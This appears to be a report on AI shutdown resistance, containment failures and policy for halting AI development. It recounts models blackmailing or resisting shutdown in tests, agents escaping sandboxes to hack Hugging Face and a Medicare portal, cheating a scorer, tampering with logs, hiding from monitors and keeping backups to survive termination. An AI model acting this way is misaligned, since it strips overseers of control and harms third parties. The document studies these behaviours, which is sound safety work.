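In one well-known test, a Claude 4 model managed a fictional company's email. According to Thorstad, it learned from the messages that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lawfare reports that Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies and found essentially all of them willing to do serious wrong to avoid replacement or shutdown. But Anthropic had designed the situations so that only misconduct would save the model or its mission. The results therefore show that models can behave this way, but are very weak evidence of how often they would.

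Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, ran a simpler test in 2025. According to Thorstad, it gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade explained that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. After Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade attributed the behaviour to a drive to finish the task rather than a will to survive.

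Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. In a similar test, the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately 7% of the time when given no warning and 84% of the time when told to allow a shutdown. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 attempts. It still complied every time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 attempts.

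The control experiment removed the conflict. DeepMind used the original instructions but sent the shutdown request only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. A strong drive for self-preservation should have appeared there too. (DeepMind's 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because DeepMind counted any other action as non-compliance, even if the model only tried to save its work first.)

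DeepMind doesn't claim that its instructions would always work. It tried Palisade's clarified wording and found that some resistance remained. A perfect record over 1,000 attempts is also statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that a model which resists shutdown to finish its task is doing what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Clear instructions can suppress that reasoning in one situation, but nobody can write an instruction for every situation in advance. Someone replied that the experiment gives evidence only that the model avoids shutdown to finish a particular task, not that it seeks to survive in general. The control experiment supports this reply. But avoiding shutdown to finish a task is enough to cause trouble for people who want to stop a system in the middle of its work, as a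 laboratory that decided to pause would have to do.

### Shutdown during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested models in more ordinary situations. The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on software, inserted a request to stop, and observed the next response. The recordings came from three sources, 50 from each: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of tasks for agents that type commands into a computer) and SWE-chat (sessions with real developers). Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording gave 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request really came from their operator.

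Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The rates varied widely between models and depended heavily on the signature check. On Terminal-Bench, Biyani and colleagues also tested requests without a signature and, separately, fake requests planted in files or query results that the models read during a task. In both tests, the correct response was to keep working.

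| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

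Some apparent resistance to shutdown is reasonable caution. If a model stopped whenever any text told it to, a stranger could shut it down by planting a sentence in a file. Fable 5 almost never obeyed planted requests, but it also ignored nearly a quarter of genuine ones when it had no way to check them. When requests were signed, it obeyed every one on Terminal-Bench. This is encouraging because operators can add a signature check without retraining the model.

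On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures (roughly 180 cases in 21,000) came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the request doesn't explain them. The most common reason the model gave there was that the task came first. In other cases, it gave nearly finished work as the reason, or treated a warning about its computing budget as a deadline to work faster. Not all of the failures were defiance, since in nearly a fifth of those on SWE-chat the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

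Low rates still matter if someone has to stop many agents at once. If 0.3% of 10,000 agents ignored an order to stop, 30 would carry on. In these tests, the operator could still have ended the models' programs from outside, and the experimenters blocked any commands the models tried to run. The tests measured whether a model would agree to stop, not whether it could prevent people from stopping it. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would have scored as fully compliant.

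Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models estimated how likely each recording was to be an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, their estimates were about 95% or more for both sets of benchmark tasks, but only 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% for real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to normal behaviour, though only for software work and goals set by users. A model that had picked up an unwanted goal in training might resist shutdown more.

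### Would a corrigible system build a corrigible successor?

An AI that helps to build its successor could lose corrigibility even if it never resisted shutdown itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists keeping the shutdown switch working when the AI modifies itself as one aim of that design, but Soares and colleagues proved that their version fails to do this. In their example, a machine starts a construction project and writes software to control the heavy equipment. Making the equipment obey shutdown commands would take slightly longer, and the machine won't spend the extra time. It skips this step however bad it would be if the equipment kept running after a shutdown, because the correction f makes up for that loss in advance. Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but it makes the machine act as if it had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

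The off-switch game has a similar weakness. Suppose M1 is 90% sure of its actions and its overseers err 10% of the time, so it defers to them. M1 is designing M2, which will have the same overseers but which M1 expects to be right 99% of the time. By M1's calculation, an M2 that acts alone is worth 9.7 per decision and one that defers is worth about 8.9. M1 therefore has a reason to build a successor that doesn't defer, even though M1 itself does. If M1 submitted that design for approval, people could veto it, but they would need to understand what they were approving.

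Nayebi comes closest to a solution, but in his model any new agent the machine creates receives the same five values, word for word, by definition. He doesn't prove that the machine would pass them on if it had a choice, or that they would mean the same thing to a successor built on a different principle. If an attacker or a faulty update changed the values, there would be no general way to tell whether the altered agent would ever misbehave, again because of the halting problem, though people could check whether it misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

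Other work leaves out the requirement that an AI's successors also accept shutdown. Thornley's three conditions for solving the shutdown problem, as Thorstad lists them, don't mention successors, and Thorstad deliberately sets the requirement aside. None of the language model experiments above tests it either. An experimenter could ask a model that reliably accepts shutdown to prepare training data for a new model, then measure whether the new model also accepts shutdown.

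For now, people still run the training and can train each new model to accept shutdown, so corrigibility doesn't have to pass from one model to the next without human help. But AI already does some of that work, and even a small risk of losing corrigibility in each generation adds up. If each new generation had an independent 99% chance of staying corrigible, the chance that all of the next 50 did so would be about 61%. At one generation a month, that would take just over four years. Laboratories can improve those odds by testing every model before it starts work on the next one, as long as models behave the same way after the test as during it.

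## Have the barriers around AI systems held so far?

A laboratory has to test a new model before trusting it, and must keep the model from doing damage during the tests. Containment means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside a set boundary. Writers on AI identified the main difficulty with containment between 2010 and 2012. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute published accounts of AI agents that broke into other people's systems during tests, or tried to.

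### An AI in a box

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested building the first advanced AI systems inside a simulated world and letting no information pass between that world and ours until people had seen how the systems behaved. He pointed out that a perfectly leakproof arrangement would be pointless, because people must at least observe the systems for them to be of any use, and what people observe can affect how people act. He also wanted to keep information about people from leaking in, because a much smarter system that understood human psychology might persuade people to let it out.

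In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered sealing it off physically, restricting its answers, and resetting it after each one so that it couldn't pursue a plan over several conversations. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

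Yampolskiy took up Chalmers's proposal in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). He treated it as a version of a computer security problem from 1973, how to stop a program from passing on the data it handles, even through channels that nobody designed for communication. He proposed allowing very little communication with the AI and preferring questions that people could in principle answer themselves. He hoped this would delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from its answers, but he didn't claim it would work forever.

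The trade-off is easier to see in bits. A yes or no carries one bit, and picking one drug from a list of 1,024 candidates takes ten. A one-megabyte program takes about eight million, which leaves plenty of room for something its readers would miss. A short answer can also do a lot of damage, such as a false "yes" when asked whether a reactor is safe to start.

AI agents in 2026 are much less confined than the oracle. They write and run code, install other people's software and often use the internet, so the boundaries around them have deliberate openings. The failures below came through these openings or through connections left open by mistake. None of them was related to the proofs that perfect containment is incomputable.

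### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent taking the test ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents often need extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI also ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products.

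In May, agents in training runs began using the server to leave messages for one another, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the server, and they took it offline.

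OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the worker processes behind its dataset service and copied four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

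The barrier between agents had failed even earlier. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an outside review for the nonprofit Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. The agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. A sandbox designed for one agent at a time gave much less protection against a group that could share discoveries.

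OpenAI was slow to learn that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. Staff then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they were the ones its attacker had taken.

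Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. The outside review was too limited to establish how serious that lapse was. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the warnings of May and June.

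The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the old route to the internet were open. This is what we would expect if the model had learned the trick in training, though it doesn't prove that it did. That possibility matters particularly for self-improvement, because a leak during training can give the next model practice in looking for leaks, which it keeps after the first one is repaired.

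### A barrier that wasn't there

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The exercises asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions told it that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. In fact the connection was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that had built the exercises. Claude therefore had no barrier to defeat, and the three models involved behaved differently once they were outside:

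- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and in four separate runs got into its systems. It realised each time that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used that company's credentials to get further in.
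- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic at first considered the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had said they believed they were in a simulation, but it later changed its mind. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The research model had stopped in the original incident, but it kept attacking in most reruns, which made its earlier decision less reassuring than it had looked.

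The same assessment discloses a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The July search had missed this break-in because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records of model activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

### An internet connection left open on purpose

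The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The sandbox that separated the agents from the institute's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. But in 10 runs, agents went beyond the scope of the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

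In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When the project's volunteer maintainer had doubts, the agent invented other people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Chalmers had worried about something similar, a machine talking its way past a human guard, but here the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

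AISI accepts some of the blame. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some of the runs made the exercise look impossible to solve within its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they could have solved it properly. AISI's general security monitoring detected odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended every run within an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

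### The Medicare portal and other websites

Sometimes the barrier belongs to someone other than the AI's developer. On 18 June, a government website with Medicare statistics refused some information to an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent got round the refusal and reached files that weren't public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI had given the agent permission to use the internet, so the only limit of its own was that the agent should respect other people's barriers.

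The Australian government's systems didn't detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why. OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing past misbehaviour by its models, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. The damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

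Also in June, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to exchange information. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that some posts were about getting around sandbox restrictions and preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator started deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name beginning "ZZZ" so it would last longer.

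OpenAI had another failure after announcing its repairs. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to a Press Trust of India report that month, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident by 25 September.

### How long it took to notice

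The table shows how many days passed from the start of each incident until the organisation running the agents knew about it, and until the organisation first responded. Anthropic gives only the month for its cases, so those rows show the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Start | Days until it knew | Days until it acted | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | 26 May | about 0 | 40 | took the server offline |
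| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 54 | 84 | told the government |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 | 8 | stopped the tests |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | 5 at most | 5 at most | stopped the run |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three cases | April | 85–114 | 84–113 | stopped all cyber tests |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | 182–242 | 173–203 | stopped all cyber tests |
| AISI | 25 July | 3 | 3 | stopped the runs |

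In three rows of the table, the companies acted before they knew the full extent of what had happened. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym because of an alert about its own systems and linked the alert to Hugging Face a day later. Anthropic stopped its tests as soon as it saw signs of an open connection, identified three of the break-ins the next day, and found the fourth only in August.

The delays mostly depended on whether anyone was looking. AISI's monitoring detected strange traffic, though nobody had designed it to watch the tests. Anthropic had the evidence in its own records for months before it searched them, and the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Better monitoring could greatly shorten delays like these. It would have helped less in the case in the table's first row, where part of OpenAI knew almost at once but the company took 40 days to act.

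Even when people respond quickly, these agents can do a lot before anyone steps in. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine beneath their sandbox and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

Taking months to find a fault matters more when new models arrive faster. If a laboratory produced a new model every month, a fault that took 54 days to find could pass into one or two successors first, and one that took 200 days could pass into six. Similarly, by the time Anthropic discovered what Opus 4.6 had done in January, three of the company's later models had already broken into real systems during exercises from the same supplier.

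### Why there is no failure rate

Only six of the 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500, but most of the runs probably didn't combine an open connection, an instruction to attack something and a target that the model couldn't reach. When Anthropic simulated a situation of that kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Quoting either the overall rate or the simulation rates alone could be misleading.

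AISI's numbers lie in between. Nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or 21%, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The timing of the reports is also misleading. Most of them came out between July and September 2026, but some of the incidents had happened months earlier. Several were found only because the Hugging Face break-in made people search, and laboratories that haven't searched have nothing to report. No one publishes a count of the tests in which an agent looked for a way out and didn't find one.

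Most of the known cases happened in tests with safeguards switched off, so they exaggerate the danger from products on sale. Anthropic calculates that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three break-ins it disclosed in July, and OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. These are the companies' own assessments, made afterwards. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because, after reading the reasoning, it also concluded that nothing was real.

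That defence also helps less with self-improving AI than with chatbots. Self-improvement would happen inside laboratories, with unreleased models, in the training and testing environments where most of these barriers failed.

### What remains after the agents stop

The power switch discussed earlier still worked, since the runs stopped when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI decided to stop them. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to evade oversight, and the agents in Anthropic's and AISI's cases were still working on the tasks people had given them.

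On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator access. The responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but they had missed one version, which they shut down on 29 July.

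## Could people halt AI development in time?

Halting AI development would take more than ending a few runs, as OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did after those incidents. People would have to stop the research and training that produce the next model, perhaps at several companies at once, before the systems became too capable to supervise.

### What a delay costs

Suppose people need 30 days to notice a problem and decide to halt, and each generation of AI doubles capability on some measure, such as the time horizon. Capability grows about 1.2-fold before the halt if a generation takes four months, and 4.4-fold if a generation takes two weeks. A delay of d days multiplies capability by 2^(d/g), where g is the generation time in days. The table applies this formula to the 30-day example and three real delays from 2026.

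| Delay | Growth at four months per generation | At one month | At two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (OpenAI links the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents) | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 54 days (OpenAI finds the Medicare intrusion) | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold | 14-fold |
| 118 days (Anthropic decides it has met its acceleration threshold) | 2-fold | 15-fold | 340-fold |

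The last row runs from 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold, to 10 November, when Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, so this delay probably did little harm. The same delay would be far more dangerous if each new generation of models took two weeks.

New models may already arrive more often than every four months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. No public evidence shows that any of them was twice as capable as the one before.

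An alarm has to go off early enough to allow for the system's growth during the delay before a halt. If the system can grow 4.4-fold in that time, the alarm must go off at less than a quarter of the level above which people can't safely supervise it. If it can grow 340-fold, the alarm must go off at about 0.3% of that level. A system that far below the danger level may look harmless, so a halt would be hard to justify to anyone losing money because of it.

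Deciding in advance when to stop could shorten delays like the 40 days OpenAI took to act after its agents first reached the internet. If people in the 30-day example take 10 days to notice a problem and 20 to decide to stop, a rule that triggers a halt automatically would eliminate the 20 days. At two weeks per generation, growth before the halt would then be 1.6-fold instead of 4.4-fold. Forethought similarly recommends putting strong safeguards in place before AI takes over the research.

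In September 2026, more than 20 researchers argued for early preparation, including Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They were writing in a personal capacity (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). The Centre for the Governance of AI summarises their paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They write that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months or less.

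They don't claim that this will happen. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they accept that limited compute, diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation or slow training runs could prevent it. But if a year's progress did take only a few weeks, a 30-day delay would let through about a year's worth of it. They therefore want governments to prepare several measures before they need them:

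- auditors inside the leading companies, and regular reports on how much of the research AI does
- safety requirements that a company must meet to continue development
- a speed limit on the growth of capabilities
- the option to shut down high-stakes experiments
- secure, isolated environments for AI research, such as networks with no outside connection
- international agreements to slow progress if necessary, with tools for checking compliance

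### When a company stops by itself

A developer can stop its own work faster than anyone else can, because it controls the computers and employs the staff. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face break-in it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code, and that its new security requirements came at "great cost". Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. This pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, while Fortune reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* says the company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

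The second pause began after an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, which agents might otherwise have used during training, and resumed training on 1 October.

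The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more security holes at OpenAI in a pilot review, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

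OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a release protects the public from a model, but it doesn't stop the company from using it in research, where it could help build the next one.

Anthropic's pause affects a different part of the process, pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves and that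 a thief could copy. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has also paused new general releases until it gets better at flagging misuse. It will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

A delay in pretraining doesn't stop the rest of the loop. Anthropic's existing models can keep helping researchers look for better methods, and the January run can use whatever they find. If software efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli derived from model prices, a six-week delay would make the January run about 14% more efficient. Moving staff to safety work should reduce that gain.

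Outsiders can't easily check any of this because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay. The post still argues that the company did move something, because its prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

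Competition limits how long a company will wait. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that companies may all agree that a slowdown would be safer and still not want to go first, because rivals could take their customers, investors and best researchers.

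She also describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pause gives people more time for testing, but that won't help much if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

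### Agreeing on the stopping point beforehand

A company can also set a threshold, meaning a level of capability or rate of progress at which it promises to act. It can make this promise most easily while the threshold is far away, but would find it hardest to keep when stopping meant losing its lead.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge from its policy in February and would now pause only with a significant lead over its competitors. Rodriguez describes a similar clause in OpenAI's framework, which since 2025 has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' commitments are thus weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners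 is greatest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August.

Even a sincere commitment needs a threshold that people can recognise. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic can meet its threshold for doubled progress by expecting the doubling, even before observing it. This lets the company act before the acceleration is complete, but also leaves more room for judgement.

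The threshold was well within the margin of error of METR's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, read its report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic had said that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Better data might have shown sooner whether Anthropic had crossed it, but there will be some delay with any threshold for a growth rate, because measuring a rate takes time.

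Crossing the threshold doesn't seem to have stopped anything by itself. Anthropic disclosed its training delay two weeks before it decided that it had met the threshold, and Amodei says the company delayed to reach a higher standard of safety. So the best-documented threshold for self-improvement has worked as a warning, and people still have to decide separately whether to halt.

OpenAI used a different kind of rule for its largest run in August. Campus Technology quotes it as saying that the run would stay on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment and tested the safeguards. A safety case, a term used by engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. If a company needs one before training can continue, 30 days of indecision delay the project by 30 days without making the model more capable. With an ordinary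 threshold, the model keeps improving while people argue about whether it has crossed the threshold.

This only helps if the evidence is good and someone independent judges it. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release. All American companies would face the same rule, so none could use the excuse that a domestic competitor is cutting corners.

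The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether regulatory "red lines", or fixed limits, were a good idea, though almost all favoured more transparency. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some early laws require transparency about advanced AI but don't focus on how far companies have automated their research. A government would need that information to know when to halt development.

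### Slowing each turn of the loop

Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. He compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

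A minimum wait between generations would have a small effect at first and a larger one as the loop speeds up. If a generation takes four months, a 14-day wait makes it about 12% longer. If a generation takes two weeks, the same wait doubles its length, which cuts growth during the 30 days people might need to react from 4.4-fold to 2.1-fold. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it to between 1.2- and 1.3-fold. A minimum wait also rules out growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, because Ord showed that such growth requires generation times that shrink towards zero.

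The calculation assumes that progress depends on the newest model doing the research. During the wait, people and older models could keep finding improvements, and a laboratory might compensate by making each generation a larger step. It could also give an older model better tools, or train several smaller models that don't individually count as advancing the frontier. The rule would still slow progress, but by less than calculated.

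The exemption for safety work is another weak point. A model might write a program that detects faults in training runs. The program would make training safer but also cheaper, and the savings could pay for a more capable successor. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's could help, because they could see what the exempt models were doing.

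Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He fears that officials with the power to stop AI would be hard to control, and that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Limiting the rules to a few very large developers would spare smaller ones the expense, but the large ones could still influence how the rules were written.

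In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a way of slowing down that is meant to avoid some of these costs. They would first specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research into safety, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs, but they think this approach would require preparation.

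Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, opposes a general slowdown of AI-assisted research. In *Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional, he supports laws to keep people in practical control of how AI systems develop their successors. But he argues that using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice and that blanket restrictions would hurt economic growth, medicine and national security. Amodei also thinks that AI research without human involvement would be dangerous, so the two disagree mainly about research that people still direct. Most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic came from AI assisting people, so a rule that applied only to research without human control would do little to slow it.

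### Chips, data centres and treaties

A government can also limit the computers that AI runs on. Few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centres need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide. A government could therefore block chip sales, require licences for large training runs, or order a data centre to switch off its machines. These controls would bind even companies that hadn't agreed to pause.

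Blocking chip sales would do little against a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no new chips. The government would have to control how companies use the chips they already have. That is harder, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and run automated AI researchers the next, and an agent writing code for a bank looks much the same from outside as one writing code for the next AI model.

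A fixed limit on the size of training runs becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls 3.2-fold a year, then after two years a developer can match what the limit originally allowed with about a tenth of the compute. A training run at the limit would achieve what once took about ten times as much. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and lower it much faster if AI researchers sped up algorithmic progress.

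How badly this weakens the controls depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from their data. If it can't, freezing the supply of compute would slow the search for better algorithms too. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains were greater at larger scale, which also suggests that a freeze would slow software progress. But if AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the algorithms could keep improving under the limit until a run of the permitted size produced a system that the limit was meant to prevent.

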